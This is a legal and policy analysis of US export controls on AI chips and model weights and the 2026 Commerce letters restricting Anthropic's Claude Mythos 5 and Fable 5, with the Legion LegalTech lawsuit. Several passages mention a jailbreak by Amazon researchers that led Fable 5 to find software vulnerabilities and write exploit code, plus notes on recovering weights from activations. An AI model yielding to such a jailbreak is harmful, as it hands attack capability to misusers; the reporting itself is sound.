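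Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a TPP of just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. WilmerHale calls the threshold low, since the previous administration's unenforced rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's capacity among several sites, because BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work as a single system.

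The rule does not define "remote access", despite its title. WilmerHale says the term generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The missing definition matters less than it would in a rule about people, because the threshold depends on how much computing power the data centre provides. But it is unclear how the rule treats a Chinese company that reserves 1,000 H100s and uses only 100. TPP measures what chips can do, whether or not anyone runs them, so BIS could reasonably count all 1,000, which would apply an ability test to the company.

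### Who has to get the licence

The duty falls first on the chip supplier, who must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the concern before going ahead.

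The duty can also fall on a data centre that had no part in importing the chips. A change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so an operator that later starts to provide that much computing power to a Chinese customer needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved.

Individual users do not matter under this test. If a data centre in Toronto rents 1,000 H100s, or almost 16 million TPP, to a Vancouver company whose parent is headquartered in Shanghai, the arrangement needs a licence even if everyone at the Vancouver company is Canadian. If the data centre rents the same chips to an independent Canadian company with an entirely Chinese staff, it needs no licence under section 744.24, unless the work is for a company in one of the listed countries. A Delaware subsidiary of the Shanghai parent would not be a "foreign person" under the EAR, but the chip rule would still cover it because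 of its parent.

The legal basis for new shipments is fairly conventional. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with the goods, and these goods cross a border. The legal basis for covering existing arrangements is weaker. A data centre that already provides "significant" computing power to companies in the listed countries must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition those licences would lift. The theory that a change of use is a transfer doesn't seem to help, because an operator that continues as before has not changed the use.

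### Could the same technique work for models?

This approach could work where a developer has put a copy of the weights abroad. For example, a US developer might install a model on servers in Ireland to serve European customers. BIS could require a licence to send the weights there if the developer knew that the servers would provide the model to companies from the listed countries. If the operator in Ireland later began to serve such a company, BIS could treat that as a transfer. BIS would not have to decide whether a prompt or an answer is an export.

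The technique works less well for a model that runs only in the United States. When a company in Shanghai prompts a model in Virginia, the weights stay there, so BIS has no shipment to attach a condition to. The chip rule has the same limit. If the Shanghai company rents chips in a Virginia data centre, and those chips have never left the United States, no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country has occurred. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would cover both cases.

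For overseas data centres, the chip rule already covers some model services. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that "for" a company includes indirect arrangements. For example, if a data centre rents chips to a French firm that trains a model for a Chinese company or provides it with one, BIS would count the computing power used for that work. A chip supplier may therefore have to ask who uses the models that its data-centre customers' clients train or provide.

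A numerical threshold would be harder to carry over to model access. Training a large model takes many chips for weeks or months, so it makes sense to ignore small customers. But a single dangerous answer from a model may be enough to cause harm. A threshold would better suit concerns about distillation, which takes large numbers of answers.

A rule based on headquarters would also leave out almost everyone who works for the developer. The Canadian engineer works for an American company, so she could train the model, test it, read its logs, answer customers' questions and manage her colleagues' permissions without counting towards any threshold. A Chinese colleague could do the same, although the ordinary deemed export rules would still apply to any controlled technology either of them saw.

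## Only the weights: the control of 2025 and what it meant for developers

The chip rule of November 2026 also repealed the only published rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had aimed at AI models themselves. BIS issued that rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List. Only contact with the weights counted as access to a model, and no US agency has written a narrower definition. BIS stated that it was imposing "no new restrictions" on apps and APIs.

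BIS reasoned that a network without its trained weights produces meaningless output. A rival with only the architecture and code would still need thousands of advanced chips to train its own weights. Someone who obtains the weights can remove the model's safeguards more easily and can copy the file anywhere. A foreign customer using the model through an API can do neither, and the developer can close the customer's account.

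### What the entry covered

The new entry was numbered 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS had classified weights as technology. That mattered for foreign staff because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code.

The entry controlled the "parameters" of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters were any values learned during training, and operations were the mathematical steps of training, including later fine-tuning. In BIS's worked example of a simple layer with N weights, running one piece of data forward through the layer takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations. By the same formula, a model with a trillion weights that uses all of them on every token (a word or part of one) would reach the threshold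 after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

A developer could not stay below the threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers. If more than a tenth of the operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was itself unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too.

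### Published models and models built on them

The entry excluded published weights, whatever the model's size. BIS judged that for the time being the benefits of open models, such as those to small companies and safety researchers, outweighed the risks. The entry also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. As published models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed ones.

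Many companies train published models further. Under the entry, the resulting model stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure was apparently the number of operations needed to match the best published model, though the cross-reference is unclear because the entry has two notes numbered 2.

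The entry sets this limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but summaries of it differ. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* gives 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent, and BIS's own preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵. The entry prevails because it is the regulation. Its figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of the main threshold.

### The exemption for foreign employees

Exporting controlled weights to any destination required a licence. Without an exemption, a US developer would have needed a licence for each foreign researcher who worked with the weights. BIS therefore exempted deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in one of 19 places. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an unofficial copy of the amendments, lists them: the United States, Canada, Australia,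 New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe.

The exemption depended on where the employer was headquartered, not on the employee's nationality. The Canadian engineer and a Chinese colleague could both have loaded the weights at their US employer without a licence. If she had moved to the California laboratory of a Swiss company, the exemption would no longer have applied, because Switzerland was not on the list. The laboratory would have needed a licence to show her its controlled weights, and BIS would probably have refused one.

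The exemption lifted only the worldwide licence requirement. A separate anti-terrorism control on the same entry applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian researcher at a US developer might still have needed a licence. BIS took the term "permanent regular employee" from its existing rules on deemed reexports, where it means roughly someone employed for at least a year or a full-time contractor who works only for that company. A summer intern would probably not have qualified. An outside evaluator employed permanently by a British testing firm, for example, might have qualified, because the exemption did not require the employer to have trained the model.

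The exemption also did not cover shipments, such as the engineer taking the weights to Toronto on a drive. A licence exception allowed companies from the listed countries to keep weights abroad, but only in facilities that met strict security standards, including server rooms without windows, so it would not have covered a drive in her bag.

### When the control ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS would not enforce the rule in the meantime, though the title implies that the rule had already been rescinded.

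The formal repeal took another 18 months. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier official notice of that rule had mentioned rescinding only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of the new chip rule, where it wrote that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS appears not to have replaced it with a new control on weights.

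A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained in force after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A company that sent controlled weights abroad without authorisation that autumn was breaking the rule, and BIS could still have decided to enforce it. Some lawyers nevertheless date the repeal to May 2025. Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that month that BIS had rescinded the rule the previous week, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) still put the rescission in 2025.

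Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations when the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The entry exempted most foreign employees of US developers, but the order contained no such exemption.

### Sorting the technical staff

The exemption meant that, for most employees of US developers, no one had to ask what contact with the weights counted as a "release". The question did arise for interns and for staff of companies from unlisted countries, and it would arise for every foreign employee if BIS brought back the control without the exemption. The Diffusion Rule did not change the definition of "release", so the 2016 disclosure test applied.

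| Technical staff | What they handle | Are the weights revealed to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers with read permission on weight storage | Files they are able to open | Only if they open them |
| Engineers who deploy encrypted weights | Files they cannot read | No, as long as they lack the key |
| Interpretability researchers who inspect activations | Numbers the model computes from its weights | Usually not, but large collections are a doubtful case |
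| People who fine-tune through an interface | Training examples and the adjusted model's answers | No, unless they can download the new weights |
| People who only prompt | Answers | No |

An engineer who opens a weight file sees rows of numbers that mean nothing to her. Showing them to her would probably still be a release, because the numbers themselves were the controlled technology. The entry set no minimum, so a literal reading would cover a single layer or even a single number, though BIS seems unlikely to have enforced that. More often, an engineer starts a program that loads the weights onto chips and never sees them. It is unclear under the rule whether the weights have then been "revealed" to her. Copying them to her own drive might count as a transfer.

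Engineers who deploy encrypted weights are an easier case, because they move a file between servers and can't inspect its contents without the key. An engineer who also administers the server that runs the model might be able to copy the decrypted weights from its memory. Being able to copy them is not in itself a release, although a cautious company would assign deployment and server administration to different people.

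Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers. Many of them study activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. Activations change with every prompt and are not learned during training, so a researcher who looks at a few of them has not received any weights.

A large collection of activations is a less clear case, because it can be enough to calculate the weights. Much of a network consists of steps that multiply incoming activations by a table of weights, W. If X holds the activations going into such a step for many different inputs and Y holds the results, then Y = WX. The researcher can solve for W with enough independent inputs, and 10,000 are enough for a step that takes in 10,000 numbers. A complete record of activations on both sides of a step therefore contains its weights in another form, and the entry did not specify whether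 sharing such a record counted as releasing the weights.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through an interface uploads examples, and the developer's servers adjust a copy of the weights. The customer can use the adjusted model but never receives it. BIS accepted this arrangement, since its security guidelines mention fine-tuning as a proper use of a restricted API. The treatment of an "adapter", a small set of extra weights that some methods train while leaving the original model unchanged, is uncertain. A customer who can download the adapter has values learned during training. Read literally, the control could cover these values as parameters, even though they are useless without the rest of the model.

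The rule clearly did not cover people who only prompt a model. BIS added, in its guidelines for approved overseas data centres, that it would prohibit API access there only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

### Log readers, support staff and administrators

Logs, support tickets and customers' admin consoles do not contain the model's weights, so the control did not cover the people who worked with them, even if they read dangerous answers from the model.

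Administrators of the developer's own systems can open the weights or let others open them, but that ability is not itself a release. Section 734.19 would still apply to an administrator who gave a decryption key to a foreign colleague not covered by the exemption, knowing that the colleague would use it to read the weights.

The security guidelines for overseas data centres covered more people than the licence requirement did. According to AGORA's copy, the operator had to plan how to vet "all individuals granted access" to the building or the corresponding systems. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a country under a US arms embargo. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting. This was an ability test based on employment history rather than citizenship. A log reader or administrator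 whose tools ran on the data centre's systems might have needed vetting even if the developer needed no licence for them.

The guidelines also required operators to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that led to the weights, directly or indirectly. If the limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

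### What a control on weights leaves unprotected

BIS justified the rule partly by the danger that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. But a foreign user may be able to get such help from a hosted model without obtaining the weights. BIS had a good reason to treat the two cases differently, because a developer can monitor a hosted model and block a dangerous user, while nobody can recall stolen weights. Still, this left much of the protection to the developer's filters, and the licence requirement set no standard for them. The requirement also did nothing to stop a competitor from collecting a hosted model's answers for distillation.

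The threshold could also miss dangerous models. BIS used training operations as a rough measure of ability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. A developer with a more efficient method might use only 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one above the threshold, and its weights would need no licence under the entry.

Entry 4E091 also did not cover knowledge of how to train a model. Yet BIS attributed part of the lead of closed models over open ones to "proprietary algorithmic advances", and it told overseas data centres to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as weights. If the Canadian engineer had memorised her employer's training methods and taken a job in Shanghai, the entry would not have controlled the knowledge she took with her.

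## The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imposing a licence requirement on two whole models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. This was a much blunter measure than the control on weights. Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew it in a third on 30 June.

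Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration.

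### What the first letter required

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's licensing requirement. Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting or reexporting either model or transferring it within a foreign country. The requirement expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports, and it applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

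HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* matches these acts to the EAR's ordinary definitions, including release of the model to a foreign person in the United States. But according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), before these letters Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick identified the two models by name, which doesn't settle whether "the model" meant the weights, the running service or both.

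Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve foreign military intelligence. The second power, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters Commerce had never used this second power. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's requirement covered every foreign person. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, soon challenged his authority in court.

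Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal. The licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. Licensing exports one at a time is less practical for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of potential users than for shipments of machine tools.

### "Suspend all access"

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as a directive "to suspend all access" to both models by any foreign national, including the company's own employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) likewise reported that the administration was blocking foreigners from "accessing" them. Lutnick used neither word in the letter's operative sentence and did not define access there. The EAR do not define it either.

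Anthropic's paraphrase also described a duty to apply for a licence as an order to stop. This made little practical difference, because the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and Anthropic had no licence and could not expect one that night. The change from "export" and "release" to "access" mattered much more. A foreign customer who prompts a model on an American server has access to it in the everyday sense, but it is far from obvious that anyone has sent or released the model to that customer. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

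Mayer Brown, by contrast, reads the letter as treating use through an API as a release. The operative sentence doesn't mention APIs, but the circumstances support the law firm's reading. The government was worried about a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model into giving answers that its safeguards normally block. Someone who holds the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, so a control on the weights alone would not have addressed what Amazon had found.

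Lutnick also seems to have wanted the models offline. According to a reporter's post that Backlist reproduces, Amodei told him that the ban meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

Anthropic was therefore probably right about what Lutnick wanted. His letter may not have legally required it, because a licence requirement covers only the acts it names, whatever the official intended. But Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. If it had kept serving foreign customers on a narrow reading of the letter, it would have risked prosecution over the meaning of "release".

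### Why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone

The letter did not restrict US citizens or green-card holders who used the models inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for them too because, as it later explained, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Blocking connections from abroad would not have kept out foreign persons inside the United States. A foreign person may live in Ohio, pay with an American bank card and connect from an American internet address. These details suggest where a user is, but they don't show her citizenship or whether she has a green card. Business users are even harder to check, because the developer may see only an API key shared by a company's employees, contractors and automated tools.

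Anthropic could have sorted its own staff by citizenship more easily than its customers and users, since US employers must check that each new employee is allowed to work in the country. Its statement dealt with customers and users and did not explain what the US citizens on its staff could still do with the models.

Practical reasons seem enough to explain the shutdown, since Anthropic had one evening to act and each wrong guess about a user's nationality might have counted as a violation. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, because a worldwide outage puts more pressure on a government than a request for passport details.

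Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government had lifted the requirement and there was no longer a legal reason to check nationality. Some outlets wrongly reported that it returned in mid-June with nationality checks.

### The exemption of 26 June

Lutnick addressed his second letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had led the company's negotiations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in "Annex A", to "their foreign national employees" or to "Anthropic's foreign national employees". He could change the list "at any time". He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and wrote that other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases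 Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's own programme earlier in June. Semafor also says US officials were concerned about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

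For most of these institutions, the words about employees mattered more than the annex. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, so the first letter had never required it to get a licence to use Mythos 5 in the United States, provided that only US persons used it there. The second letter added permission for the foreign employees of listed companies. It set no limit by nationality, so a Chinese engineer could use Mythos 5 on the same terms as a Canadian one.

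The second letter is also better evidence than the first of what Commerce thought it was controlling. Lutnick explained that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, and lifted the licence requirement for them on that basis. Anthropic then restored those partners' use of the model. Lutnick apparently assumed that this use would otherwise have required a licence, at least when the person using it was foreign.

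His decision to exempt Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 also suggests that Commerce was controlling access to services rather than weights. The two share an underlying model, so their weights are presumably the same or nearly so. If Commerce had been controlling the weights, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could now have loaded them under the name Mythos 5 but would have needed a licence to load almost the same file under the name Fable 5. The distinction makes more sense between two services, one for vetted organisations and one for the public. Oddly, though, it let Anthropic's foreign staff use the version with fewer safeguards but not the safer one.

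### The withdrawal and the return of Fable 5

Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the third letter, lists Anthropic's three commitments: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reconsider "the necessity of reimposing a license requirement" if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

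Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automatic filter that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to *Fable 6*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This sounds more like approving a product than making a decision about exports. Anthropic satisfied the government by changing what the model would answer, and did not have to start checking who its users were.

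Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. *Fable 6* dates the end of the controls on the model to 26 June, but foreign persons outside the exempt groups still needed a licence until 30 June. Even after that, Anthropic restored the model only to the US organisations that the government had approved, so its foreign partners were still waiting after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was coordinating with officials about its other American and foreign partners.

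### What the letters meant for the five groups

Lutnick sorted people by nationality and employer, not by what their jobs involved. The table shows how his first two letters apply to foreign persons in each of the five groups, assuming, as he apparently did, that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

| Foreign persons who are | Under the letter of 12 June | Under the letter of 26 June |
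|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic needs a licence to give them the weights or let them use either model | Anthropic's employees may work with Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 |
| Evaluators | Anthropic needs a licence to let them prompt either model | Employees of Anthropic and listed organisations may test Mythos 5 |
| Log readers | Unclear, because logs contain answers and not the model | Clear only for Mythos 5 logs, and only for exempt employees |
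| Support staff | They may answer tickets, but Anthropic needs a licence if they run the model to reproduce a fault | Exempt employees may run Mythos 5 |
| Administrators | Unclear if they can give themselves use of the model but never do | Clear only for Mythos 5, and only for exempt employees |

If the assumption is wrong and only the weights counted, the first letter covered far fewer people, much as entry 4E091 would have without its exemption for employees. On either reading, the third letter removed the requirement for all five groups, but the ordinary EAR rules still applied to any controlled technology they saw, such as unpublished training code.

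Rozenshtein warned soon after the first letter that even a control limited to the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The second letter only partly removed this difficulty. Anthropic had to improve the safeguards on Fable 5, but the exemption for its foreign employees applied to Mythos 5. On the broad reading, if the Canadian engineer worked on those safeguards, from 26 June she could test an attack on Mythos 5, but Anthropic would have needed a licence before she could check whether the new filter stopped it on Fable 5.

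### Contractors, evaluators and log readers

The scope of the exemption in the 26 June letter depended on who counted as an "employee". The Diffusion Rule's exemption had used BIS's term "permanent regular employee", which includes some full-time contractors, but the main sentence of the letter has only "foreign national employees". If the engineer worked at Anthropic through a staffing agency, a literal reading would have excluded her as the agency's employee, even if Anthropic's own employees did the same work. A cautious company would have kept her away from Mythos 5 until BIS confirmed that she was covered. The same problem arises wherever a company outsources support work.

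Outside evaluators fared worse. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private testing organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. AISI is part of a foreign government and therefore a foreign person, so on the broad reading Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it test the model again a few weeks later. The first letter made no exception for allies, and Gizmodo reported that President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, did not face this restriction and tested both the original and the new safeguards.

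Without a licence, Anthropic could have let a private testing firm incorporated in the United States use the models through staff who were US persons, but it needed a licence for each foreign tester. From 26 June, the firm's foreign employees could test Mythos 5 if the firm was listed in the annex. The position of its freelance testers was as unclear as that of other contractors.

The position of log readers is the least clear, because the models' earlier answers remained stored after the models were switched off. Anthropic required Fable 5 conversations to be kept for 30 days, so those from the first days after the launch were still within that period when the control ended. The first letter required a licence to release "the model" to a foreign person. A Canadian reviewer who read a stored conversation in late June would have seen Fable 5's answers, but she could not have asked it anything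 and would not have received the model itself. Anthropic's phrase "all access" might cover what she did, but the letter's verbs do not describe it well.

Lutnick's first letter was an order to Anthropic. It put no direct duty on customers, such as a hospital or bank, that had used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June and kept their own logs. If the hospital's Canadian auditor opened those logs a week later, she received old answers from her employer, not from Anthropic. Only a very broad definition of access would make this an export of the model by Anthropic.

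### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. The members were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), asked for a reply by 26 June.

The members asked why Commerce saw a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, who had carried out the technical tests, and whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether they had given the company a chance to fix the problem. Finally, they asked what criteria Commerce would use to grant a licence or lift the requirement, and who would decide. Lutnick lifted the requirement twelve days later, but his third letter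 did not clarify the criteria for imposing it again.

None of the twelve questions was about whether using a hosted model is an export or which of Anthropic's employees needed a licence. The members described the letter as a licence requirement on the model's "public distribution" and later asked who could restore "access", without asking how either term related to "release". A company that wants to restore the model for some of its staff needs to know exactly what the requirement covers, though the omission is understandable while the model is unavailable to everyone.

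### Kessler's testimony and what followed

At a hearing in July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, about the first letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval.

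This answers only part of what the four members asked. They wanted to know whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, the statute requires before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler described how BIS issues is-informed letters, but Lutnick had also relied on the power over emerging technologies. A shorter procedure for letters does not by itself show that he could skip the steps attached to that power.

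Kessler denied that the letter was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible if officials thought that even very strong safeguards left too much risk, but Kessler did not say this in his quoted answers.

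"Dissemination" is less precise than any word in the first letter's operative sentence. It could mean copying the weights, selling subscriptions or passing on answers. Kessler used it again when a member asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the President's executive order of 2 June. That order sets up a voluntary process in which developers can show new models to the government before release and help choose the first "trusted partners".

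The government had already limited another model in much the same way. At the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. When a developer agrees to a list of customers, nobody has to decide whether a prompt is an export, but the developer must still decide which of a partner's employees and contractors may use the model. The export rules do not settle that for a voluntary list.

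Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models. The chip rule of November 2026 does not clarify the June letters, because it concerns data centres and does not define "remote access". BIS may have sent similar letters to other developers, as the four members suspected. BIS does not normally publish is-informed letters, and the first two to Anthropic became public because reporters obtained copies.

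## Legion's Canadian developers: is using a model an export?

Legion LegalTech, a startup in San Jose, California, sued the government 11 days after Lutnick sent his first letter. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The software can draft documents including pleadings, discovery requests and motions, according to Santa Clara Law, where Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, studied. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* says that Legion's developers include Canadian nationals who work from Canada. They could no longer use Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off.

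Legion filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. The defendants included Lutnick but not Anthropic.

### What Legion claimed

Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions. It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion's complaint also claimed that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, and CNA reported that Legion said it would also seek a preliminary order against enforcement.

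Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which is hard to believe in full. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June, so Legion had at most four days to make the model what it called "integral to building and operating its platform". Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to Mondaq. Legion also complained of losing competitive ground, but every rival that used Fable 5 lost access on the same day.

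Legion faced a more awkward problem over causation. A plaintiff in federal court must trace its injury to the defendant, but Anthropic had switched the model off. Legion therefore stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government. But if the letter covered only the weights, as a former Commerce adviser thought possible, Anthropic had done more than the law required, and the government could have blamed Anthropic for Legion's loss. Legion had to argue both that Lutnick had restricted use of the model and that he had no power to do so.

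Legion's Canadian developers were important to the case because, on the broad reading of the letter, Anthropic could not serve them without a licence. The letter did not restrict Legion's American staff in San Jose, who lost the model because Anthropic could not check nationality.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would probably not have helped Legion much, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts functions carried out under it from most of the APA, including the provisions on judicial review. A court can still stop an official who plainly exceeds the powers Congress gave him, but that standard is hard to meet. Much of the case would therefore have depended on whether using a model is clearly outside the Export Control Reform Act's definition of an export.

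### How the suit ended

The court did not decide that question. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after which there was no order to set aside and Legion could use Fable 5 again. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

Legion's lawyers came from Spencer Fane, whose analysis of Lutnick's third letter stressed how few limits the letter put on him. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of those lawyers, Diana Shutzer, as saying afterwards that the case "was never just about Legion". In her view, the question was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Federal rules generally allow a plaintiff that withdraws a case this early to file the same claims again, so Legion could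 return to court if Commerce reimposed the requirement.

### A developer in Toronto

For Legion's developers in Canada, the legal question is whether the model left the United States. The EAR define an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, "in any manner". Suppose a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to repair a faulty function. Her prompt goes to a data centre in the United States, the model runs there, and text comes back. The text crosses the border, but the weights and the program that runs them stay in the United States. The words "in any manner" describe how an item may leave, so they don't help show that the model left.

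The page of text is a separate item. If it contains source code for Legion's drafting tool, someone has arguably exported that code to Canada. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items that are subject to the rules but not on the Commerce Control List fall into a residual class called EAR99, and ordinary software in that class generally needs no licence for Canada. Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models but did not mention the code they generated.

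This part of the law doesn't depend on the developer's nationality. If one of the Canadians flew to San Jose for a week and used the model there, nothing would leave the country, and the government would have to rely on the deemed export rule instead.

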